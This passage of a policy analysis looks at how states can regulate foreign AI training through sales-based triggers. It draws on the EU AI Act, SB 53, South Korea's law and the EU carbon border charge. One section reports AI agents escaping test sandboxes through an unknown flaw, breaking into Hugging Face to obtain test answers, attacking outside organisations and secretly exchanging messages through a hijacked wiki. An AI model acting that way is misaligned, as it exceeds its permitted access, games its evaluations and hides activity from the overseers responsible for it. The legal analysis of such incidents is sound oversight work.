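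SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thinks Chinese laboratories may now bring training home and use overseas data centres to run finished models, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

This episode shows that developers can move training quickly when they rent the chips, but not that they would move to avoid safety duties, because the US export rules deny an input instead of adding a duty. A developer under a training-stage requirement can stay where it is and pay C + D, which came to $400 million in the example. A laboratory that cannot get good chips at home does not have that option, so it will pay to move as long as moving costs less than the profit it expects from a better model. For the developer in the example,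 that profit could be billions of dollars.

Companies also respond differently to a lack of chips than to a safety rule. A laboratory without chips looks for substitutes, and Tencent's president expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. A developer that dislikes a safety duty doesn't need a substitute and can spend its money on complying or on lobbying against the rule.

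The case also shows the drawbacks of trying to control training abroad. Before the rule, Tan warned that cloud providers would have to identify their actual customers, although shell companies can hide the owner and a customer can split its work among several data centres. The host countries would lose business, and their data centres might turn to Chinese chips to avoid American conditions. A state that ties its rule to sales does not have to trace where a model was trained, though it still has to find out how the developer trained it.

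### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies sometimes withdraw from markets over regulation. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws. In the EU, companies usually delay releases instead, and the evidence that safety duties caused those delays is weak.

Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. This is a different complaint from the expense of compliance, and a regulator can reduce uncertainty by publishing clear guidance without weakening the rules. Companies that want looser rules have an interest in blaming the existing ones, so their explanations deserve some caution.

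A Governance AI study, which provides the broadest figure, found that companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes this to data protection law. The finding suggests that developers will hold back some products from a market as large as the EU, but it also implies that roughly nine in ten releases were neither delayed nor blocked. It offers little evidence of how developers would respond to safety rules that impose testing or security duties.

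The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, three months after the company had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic was choosing who could use a dangerous model, so the delay alone is not evidence that an EU rule kept the model out.

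No developer in these cases refused to sell in the EU because of a training-stage requirement. That is mildly reassuring, but the Commission has only had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so companies have had little time to show how they respond to enforcement.

### The Brussels effect and regulatory arbitrage

Some companies respond to a strict rule in a large market by following it everywhere, a response known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. The company avoids the cost of making two versions, and people in other countries get the regulated product without their governments having to act.

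In the worked example, the developer complied everywhere because doing so cost $400 million, while a separate model cost $840 million. This incentive to comply everywhere should be strongest for duties that concern the whole laboratory, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, which a developer can't do for its European customers alone. It should be weakest for duties that a developer can meet with a small change late in development, such as extra training to refuse certain requests, because the developer could make that change for one market and keep selling the original model elsewhere.

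Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for things they consider strategic, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where they clearly benefit. China already keeps strict control over training data and foreign AI systems. If governments' demands conflict, developers can't meet all of them with a single model, so they lose the saving from using one model everywhere, which drives the Brussels effect.

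They also expect companies to exploit differences between countries' rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. They suggest that President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, may have given companies a reason to shift operations to the United States. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off for governments between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they tolerate differences, companies can play one country off against another, but if each country insists on its own rules, companies may have to build separate products.

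Anderljung and colleagues had raised a similar concern in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), written when few governments had rules for advanced models. They discussed regulatory flight, the possibility that developers would move to countries with weaker rules.

A rule tied to sales addresses the concern about flight better than the broader concern about arbitrage. A company that accepted the American invitation and moved its training to Texas would still have to meet EU duties on any model it sold in the EU. But it could keep its best model out of Europe for a few months and tell legislators that the rule was to blame. Lancieri and colleagues consider this kind of influence a serious danger and warn that rules may converge on what companies want. Legislators can better judge such a threat if they have worked out what the developer would lose by leaving.

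Small states are in the weakest position, but they can improve it by adopting the same rule. In the example, a developer earning $300 million a year in profit from a state would withdraw, because complying would cost $400 million. If two such states imposed identical duties, the developer would earn $600 million from them and could comply in both for the same $400 million, so it would do better to stay.

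## Choosing whom the rule binds and when

In the worked example, a developer could escape a rule about local training by moving, but would have to leave the market to escape a rule about sales. Every rule needs a trigger, the condition that brings a developer under it. Legislators could use training on the state's territory, the developer's presence there, the model's release there, its use by a local business, or its purchase by the government.

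The event that triggers a rule can come long after the conduct the rule governs. For example, a law could forbid selling a model unless its developer had run certain tests a year earlier in another country. The sale would determine who had to comply with the testing requirement.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Foreign-trained models it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the territory | None | Every imported model |
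| The developer's presence | Models that a company with local headquarters, staff or a subsidiary trains abroad | Models from companies with no local presence |
| Placing on the market | Models offered to residents by remote access, by download or within a product | Models that a developer uses only internally or offers only elsewhere |
| Use by a local business | Any model that a local business uses, even if the developer never offered it there | Models that residents use directly |
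| Public purchasing | Models that the government buys, alone or within other products | Everything else |

A rule on local training does not cover imported models, but inspectors can visit the data centre, and the rule covers even models that the developer never releases. Such a rule would be very useful to the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power, and much less useful to the EU.

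The reach of a presence rule depends on what counts as presence. If only headquarters count, few states can regulate an important developer. If a sales office counts, the rule covers most large developers, but one that serves its customers remotely could close the office and keep selling to them. A presence rule does give the state a company to fine, and it can cover unreleased models.

If the rule binds local businesses that use a model, the state can inspect and punish them without help from abroad. But these businesses usually know little about how the model was trained. A large bank might persuade the developer to provide evidence, while a small shop would have to accept whatever the developer offered or not use the model.

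*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading developer, including the EU. Where duties applied, they usually fell on businesses that use AI, public purchasers, online platforms and companies that a regulator already supervised. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions the paper found were in binding law.

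When a government buys AI models, it can ask for things it could not demand by law. A foreign developer can agree in a contract to let officials inspect its laboratory, which removes the problem of jurisdiction. The government may not need new legislation. In July 2025, President Trump used an executive order to require US agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of political neutrality. But a developer can refuse the contract and keep selling to everybody else, so purchasing works best as a trigger for governments that buy a lot.

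A state can combine triggers, and it probably should if it cares about both imported models and dangers inside laboratories.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case shows what happens when a law lacks a suitable market trigger. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London-based company Stability AI in the English High Court for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

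British copyright law prohibits unauthorised copying in the United Kingdom. Getty Images had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model there, and it dropped its claim over the training during the trial in June 2025. Stability's London headquarters made no difference, because the law depended on where the copying happened. A safety rule that covered only training within the country would fail in the same way whenever a developer trained on rented computers abroad.

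Getty still had a claim about importing the model. The law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. This test is quite close to what a legislator would want for imported AI, since it applies domestic standards to foreign conduct.

In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim as well. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so the law could in principle apply to software. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about generated images that carried its watermarks.

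In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim. An appeal could change the meaning of "infringing copy", but it could not revive the training claim that Getty had abandoned. Courts may also disagree about what a model contains. A week after the English judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

The import claim is the more useful warning for safety rules. It failed because the law required a trace of the training in the finished model. As with the fish in Kamminga's example, complying with many training-stage requirements leaves no such trace. A rule for imported models should therefore make the developer's conduct a condition of sale, even when nothing in the model reveals it.

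### California's pork law

California has a sales rule of this kind for pork. Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of certain pork products unless each breeding pig had at least 24 square feet of space and could turn around freely.

California buys about 13% of the pork eaten in the United States and produces hardly any of it, so the law mostly affected farms in other states. Pork producers sued, estimating that compliance would raise farm costs by about 9%. They argued that the US Constitution prevents one state from effectively controlling commerce in others.

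The Supreme Court ruled against the pork producers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere. California's law treated farmers inside and outside the state alike, and many ordinary state laws affect producers in other states. The justices were divided on whether the law burdened trade too heavily for the benefits it brought. Five voted to dismiss that claim, though not all for the same reasons, and the other four would have let the case continue.

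The producers had the same choices as the AI developer in the worked example. They could convert all their farms, keep a separate supply of compliant pork for California, or stop selling there. The law applied to whoever sold the pork in California, so the state did not have to punish a farmer in Iowa. A seller could defend itself by showing that it had relied in good faith on a supplier's written certificate.

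The judgment supports sales rules only within one country. A foreign developer can't rely on the US Constitution's protection of trade between states, but its government may be able to rely on trade agreements. California could also expect certifiers to visit farms in Iowa, which is easier than getting into a laboratory in another country. Supermarkets have to buy their pork from somebody, whereas a resident can download a model without a local seller.

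### Who is a provider under the EU AI Act

Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market is the main trigger for duties under the EU AI Act. These duties fall on the provider, wherever it is established. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trade mark.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "systemic risk" and adds further duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of the large-scale harms involved, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks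 and loss of control.

When a provider must comply depends on when its model reached the market. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), providers had to comply from 2 August 2025 for new models but have until 2 August 2027 for models already on sale. A regulator may therefore be able to demand more from providers for a new model than for an older one that more people use.

All providers must keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the model and its equipment from attack, and report serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that these duties are most valuable as a connected process, in which evaluations produce evidence, documents make it usable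 by others, and incident reports cover the model after release.

### Duties across the life of a model

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, including updates, is part of the same model. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing those models, as well as from selling and using them.

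Suppose a Canadian developer wants to launch a model with systemic risk in the EU in March. By then, it must have prepared its documents and appointed a representative, and it should have notified the Commission when it learned that training would cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it should also have assessed the model at the trigger points it set in advance. The Act applies to the developer because of the March launch, but the developer has to do much of the work the year before.

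It is less clear how the rules apply when a developer keeps a model for its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the detailed report on a model under the Code is due when the provider places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the main document is the company's general safety framework. The regulator may therefore learn how the company intends to manage its risks but not what a particular unreleased model can do.

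They also point out that rules written for separate product releases do not suit models that change continuously. A provider must reassess a model with systemic risk after a material change, but it decides which changes are material. Meanwhile, employees may be using a version that has fewer safeguards and can access the company's own code and computers.

### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

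This helps somewhat with enforcement because it gives the AI Office an address in the EU to which it can send questions. But fines for breaches by model developers fall on the provider, and if the provider has no money or staff in the EU and refuses to pay, its representative is little help.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers outside the EU to have appointed an authorised representative there. Mätzler's company represents AI providers and so has an interest in this duty, but the Act does require it. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from it and from most of the documentation duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

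### Copyright and training abroad

EU legislators addressed Getty's problem in a recital to the AI Act (part of the introduction that explains the law's purpose). Under the recital, anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should follow the Act's copyright duty, wherever the copying for its training took place. The stated aim is to prevent a provider from gaining an advantage by applying lower copyright standards abroad.

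The binding article requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners' refusals to allow data mining of their works. It does not make copying in Texas an infringement of European copyright. A photographer might therefore be unable to sue over the training, but the Commission could still fine the provider for having no adequate policy.

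Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, so a provider could argue that this one goes further than the article. The legislators could have avoided this doubt by putting the words about foreign training in the article, as anyone drafting a safety rule can easily do.

### When a downstream firm becomes the provider

Many European companies adapt foreign models instead of training their own. Treating them all as developers would be unreasonable, but exempting them all would let a company make major changes to a model with no one responsible for the result.

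Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The company's documentation then has to cover only the modification and any new training data.

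Few companies currently use that much computation to modify a model. The test therefore protects small businesses, but computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computation and would not become its provider under this test.

A developer can also exclude the EU, for example with a licence that forbids distribution and use there. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. This closes a gap, but it also makes the company responsible for documents about training it did not carry out, and it may be unable to get them. The rule should discourage companies that understand it from using such models.

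### The exemption for research and testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or an AI system is put into service. It also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

These exemptions are narrower than some researchers expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models or code alongside their papers may become subject to the Act because they use public platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

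For a commercial laboratory, the harder question is when testing ends and internal use begins. Employees might test a model one week and use it to write the company's software the next. A recital suggests that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial service might be considered essential to that service.

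Location adds another difficulty. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service through its "own use in the Union". That phrase might cover use in the European offices Andrš describes, but it is hard to apply to a model that engineers use only in San Francisco.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to request documents, get access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, the rate applied in the worked example, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

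A further regulation sets out how this works. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers technical access, the choice of outside experts and a provider's right to respond before a fine.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can remove a model from the market. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the Commission cannot remove a model and that fines are its strongest power. He is right to the extent that the power works through the provider. Whether officials could keep out a model whose provider ignored both the request and the fine is a separate practical question.

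### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with little human direction. In the summer of 2026, agents from two American companies broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. These cases test the Act's market trigger because the harm came from a laboratory rather than a product on sale.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox without internet access and with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic reported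 that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods. Such requests may precede a formal investigation but do not mean a company has broken the law.

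By October the AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, and had sent both companies requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the first requests to the most advanced providers concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

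*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

#### The case that testing is exempt

The companies were testing models, and the Act exempts testing before release. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A model that nobody has placed on the market seems to have no provider as the Act defines the term.

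Huxiu's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026), a legal analysis from China, shows how the Act's definitions reinforce one another. An unreleased model appears not to count as a general-purpose model or as placed on the market, and its developer appears not to count as a provider.

Scannell makes the same argument about agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. His is a natural reading, because companies normally put a product into service on purpose.

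#### The case for coverage

A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could intervene once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has operations around the world, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that begins to operate in the real world.

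This position makes sense as policy and resembles the effects principle in international law. But that principle concerns what a state may regulate, and the EU still has to show that its legislators used that authority. The Act does deny the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

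The Commission has also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. That interpretation could apply to a model that a company relies on to provide a commercial service, but the case for applying it to a one-off hacking test is much weaker. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need changing if the exemption was as broad as some lawyers think.

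A better argument relies on models that the companies already sell. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies have other models on the EU market, and Article 55 covers risks from development as well as use. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not exempt it just by testing it again.

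That argument gives the Commission a reasonable basis for asking about security and risk assessment across the company. It is a weaker basis for fining a company over a model it never released, and it would not help against a laboratory with nothing on the EU market.

#### Reporting and the latest status

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this duty covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but may not cover future incidents.

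Two other incidents show how unclear the duty to report is. OpenAI filed a report after outside researchers found that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require one. Besides the five-day deadline for security breaches, the Code gives signatories fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. Neither deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

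As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. It has not found that either company broke the Act, so the scope of the research exemption remains undecided.

A legislator drafting a new law could avoid this dispute by requiring any developer that sells a model in the state to meet duties covering all its advanced models, including unreleased ones. The law still wouldn't reach a developer with no customers in the state, but one that sells there could no longer avoid the duties by arguing that it hadn't sold the model in question.

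### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly does this. It regulates frontier developers, defined as those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

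The law therefore reaches unreleased models more clearly than the EU Act does, but Kwon and Casper find important gaps. SB 53 refers to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but it doesn't define "extensively". The state gets summaries rather than the underlying test results, and nobody independent has to check them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the sums in the worked example.

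Its duty to report incidents is also narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions.

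SB 53 does not say what connection a foreign developer must have with California. This omission matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there, but a Chinese developer could argue that the law does not apply to training in China. California courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state. Given the ruling in the pork case, the legislature could probably remove much of this doubt by making compliance a condition of offering a model to Californians.

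### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more explicit about its reach. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a domestic representative. One test of size is whether a company's service has at least a million daily users in Korea.

The Act's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act's broad clause on foreign conduct supports the view that these duties can apply to training in California or Beijing. The clause does not settle whether they cover a model that the company never provides to anyone,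 because the Act defines developers as businesses that develop AI and provide it.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the Korean government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. In the worked example, complying cost the developer $400 million per model. A fine that small would give the developer almost no reason to comply, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or its relations with the government.

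## How the EU's carbon border charge works

A rule tied to sales can cover what a company does abroad, but officials still have to find out what it did. The EU has worked on this problem for carbon since October 2023, when it began requiring importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity to report the emissions from producing these goods. Since January 2026 importers have also owed a charge on their shipments, but none has paid yet because the EU will not sell the necessary certificates until February 2027.

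The EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to replace the free permits that protect European industry from rivals with lower carbon costs, as Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM*. The EU is phasing out the permits and raising the charge on imports to match.

### Counting emissions by product

Inside the EU, regulators count emissions by installation, usually a whole factory, whose operator must obey EU law. The EU could not count emissions from imports this way because it has no jurisdiction over entire factories abroad, according to the European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025). The Commission instead developed a method that assigns embedded emissions to each tonne of a product.

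When a steelworks in Vietnam sells to a European customer, the customer owes the charge, not the steelworks. The customer pays less if the steelworks can prove that its emissions are low. This gives the steelworks a commercial reason to keep records and open them to outsiders, even though the EU has no legal power over it. However, the EU can only ask about the goods it imports, and has no say over what the steelworks makes for other customers.

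*Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Riddell and Bonnet, 2026), a guide for exporters, explains how a factory's operator calculates a product's embedded emissions. The operator first decides which equipment belongs to the process that makes the product. It then measures the emissions directly or calculates them from the fuel and materials used. For a blast furnace, it can add up all the carbon that goes in, subtract what leaves in the iron and the solid waste, and assume the rest became carbon dioxide. Finally, it divides the emissions by the output. If a process releases 237,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide while making 100,000 tonnes of steel, the embedded emissions are 2.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel.

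Many products contain other goods that CBAM covers. A company that makes steel wire from billets has to add the emissions from making the billets, so it needs figures from its supplier, which may be in a third country.

The charge covers emissions only up to the point when the product leaves the factory. For steel and aluminium, it also excludes emissions from generating the electricity that the factory buys, so the figure for an electric furnace that runs on coal power understates its emissions. Cement and fertiliser makers must include the emissions from their electricity.

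### From authorisation to payment

Only an authorised importer can bring in these goods. Importers had to apply to their national authority by 31 March 2026 and can keep importing while they wait for a decision. Those that bring in 50 tonnes a year or less are exempt. The European Commission estimates that this threshold exempts about 90% of importers but still covers 99% of embedded emissions, since a small number of companies import nearly all the tonnage.

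An importer can use the factory's own figures only if an independent verifier confirms them. The verifier needs accreditation from an EU country's national accreditation body, but it can be a foreign company.

In the first year, the verifier must visit the factory in person. It checks that the operator has drawn the boundaries of the process correctly, and compares the reported figures with fuel invoices and meter readings. A virtual visit may be enough the next year if little has changed, but the verifier must return at least every two years. An error of more than 5% in a product's emissions counts as material, and the verifier can treat smaller errors as material too. If the verifier cannot confirm the figures with reasonable assurance, the importer must use a default value. EU officials do not need a right to enter the factory, because the operator invites the verifier in.

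The importer then declares the year's imports and their emissions. The first declarations, for goods imported in 2026, are due by 30 September 2027. A factory with several European customers can upload its data to the EU's registry once and share it with all of them.

By the same date, the importer must surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions it owes. Certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The price follows the EU ETS price, averaged quarterly for 2026 and weekly after that. Importers cannot trade certificates among themselves, so they have little reason to buy more than they need.

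An importer can surrender fewer certificates if the producer has already paid a carbon price abroad. The Commission settled the details only in November 2026, in a regulation that recognises carbon pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The producer must supply payment records and evidence of any rebates, and an independent certifier must check that it paid. Importers can instead use the default carbon price that the Commission publishes for the country, and must do so if they used a default value for the emissions.

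### The charge on one tonne of steel

The number of certificates an importer owes is:

**Q × (E − B × F − E × A ÷ P)**

Q is the quantity imported in tonnes, and E is the embedded emissions per tonne. B is a benchmark, the average for the cleanest 10% of EU plants that make the product in the same way. F is the share of that benchmark for which EU producers still get free permits, which is 97.5% in 2026. A is the carbon price the producer paid abroad per tonne of emissions, and P is the price of a certificate. (A further correction applies if the EU would otherwise give out more free permits than its limit allows. The example assumes that it does not.)

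Riddell and Bonnet apply the formula to coated flat-rolled steel from Vietnam, which had no carbon price in early 2026. They use the first-quarter certificate price of €75.36 and a default value of 2.607 tonnes, which is the EU's estimate for Vietnam (2.37 tonnes) plus a 10% mark-up. For comparison, suppose the steel came from a blast furnace with verified emissions of exactly 2.37 tonnes.

| For one tonne of steel | Verified data | Default value |
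|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 2.370 tonnes | 2.607 tonnes |
| Adjustment for free permits (1.491 × 97.5%) | 1.454 tonnes | 1.454 tonnes |
| Emissions charged | 0.916 tonnes | 1.153 tonnes |
| Cost at €75.36 | €69 | €87 |

The mark-up adds 10% to the emissions but about 26% to the charge, because the adjustment for free permits stays the same. The production method affects the charge more. Riddell and Bonnet calculate a charge of only €39 for steel made from scrap in an electric furnace, with actual emissions of 0.62 tonnes, even though this method's much lower benchmark makes the adjustment smaller.

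The 97.5% figure means that importers pay for 2.5% of their emissions in 2026 only if their steel exactly matches the benchmark. The blast furnace in the example is much dirtier than the benchmark, so its customer pays for 39% of the emissions even with verified data.

Under current law, the free share falls slowly to 90% in 2028, then to 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034. Even if the carbon price stayed the same, the charge on the verified steel would rise from €69 to €179. At a carbon price of €150 a tonne, the low end of the forecasts for 2034 that Riddell and Bonnet cite, the charge would be about €356.

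This timetable may change. In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping some free permits in CBAM industries until 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The proposal still has to be negotiated with the Parliament and the member states. A delay would presumably also slow the rise in the import charge, since CBAM exists to treat imports the same as European goods.

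### Default values

The EU admits goods without verified emissions data rather than banning them, but it charges more for them. It calculates the charge from a default emissions value for each product and country, plus a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. For fertilisers, the mark-up stays at 1%.

If the importer can't prove which country the goods came from, it has to use a general value, which the Commission bases on the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product. For the steel in the example, this raises the figure from 2.607 tonnes to 4.511. The values for known countries range from 2.343 tonnes for Japan to 9.075 for Indonesia. An importer without verified data would owe about €574 a tonne for Indonesian steel from a blast furnace.

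Default values put the burden of proof on the companies that have the emissions records, so the regulator doesn't have to show that a factory's emissions are high, or even contact the factory.

Default values also weaken the incentive to cut emissions. Every factory in a country gets the same default value, so a factory whose customers rely on it gains nothing by becoming cleaner. The dirtiest factories may prefer the default. A Vietnamese blast furnace that released 2.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would save its customer €22 in 2026 by accepting it. From 2028 the default value rises to 3.081 tonnes, and the same factory would do better to have its emissions verified. The mark-ups therefore lead more factories to verify their emissions each year, but the very dirtiest can still rely on the default.

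Small exporters may rely on default values for a different reason: verification may save too little to cover the verifier's fee. In the worked example, it saves €18 a tonne. A factory that sends 50,000 tonnes a year to the EU would save its customers nearly €900,000, while one that sends 100 tonnes would save them €1,800.

Riddell and Bonnet point out that default values can make importers pay more for cleaner steel. The default value is the same for every production method, but the benchmark varies. Some steelmakers feed an electric furnace with iron reduced without a blast furnace. This releases less carbon, so the benchmark is lower and the importer gets a smaller adjustment for free permits. With default values, the importer would owe €155 a tonne for this steel and only €87 for the dirtier steel from a blast furnace, so a clean producer has the most to lose by failing to verify its emissions.

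### Results before importers had to pay

In the first three quarters of the reporting period, importers could use default values freely, and only about 8% to 11% of them reported actual emissions. After that, they had to give actual figures or show that they had tried and failed to get them. According to the European Commission, the share of entries with actual data rose to 46% in the third quarter of 2024 and 53% by the second quarter of 2025. For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, the share rose from 25–31% to more than 90%.

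Importers owed no money in those years, so the charge cannot explain the jump. The end of unrestricted use of default values probably explains much of it, though factories had also had time to learn the method and the Commission had been running campaigns to teach it. Factories thousands of kilometres away produced figures because their customers had to ask for them, which is encouraging for regulators who need information from companies they have no authority over.

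But nobody had to verify the figures from the reporting period, so some may turn out to be wrong. The Commission describes proper verification as the next stage, and verifiers will not start checking the data for 2026 until January 2027. Importers can also now choose default values again if they pay the mark-up, so the share with actual data could fall.

Cleaner producers show early signs of benefiting. The Commission quotes a study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues, who combined companies' export data with estimates of their emissions. Companies with emissions close to or below the EU average kept their export volumes stable and raised their prices by about 2% to 3%. The prices of high-emission companies fell by around 9%. Buyers seem to have reacted to the charge before it applied. The study covers only one industry in one country, though, and the price changes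 do not show that any steelworks became cleaner.

### Sending the cleanest goods to Europe

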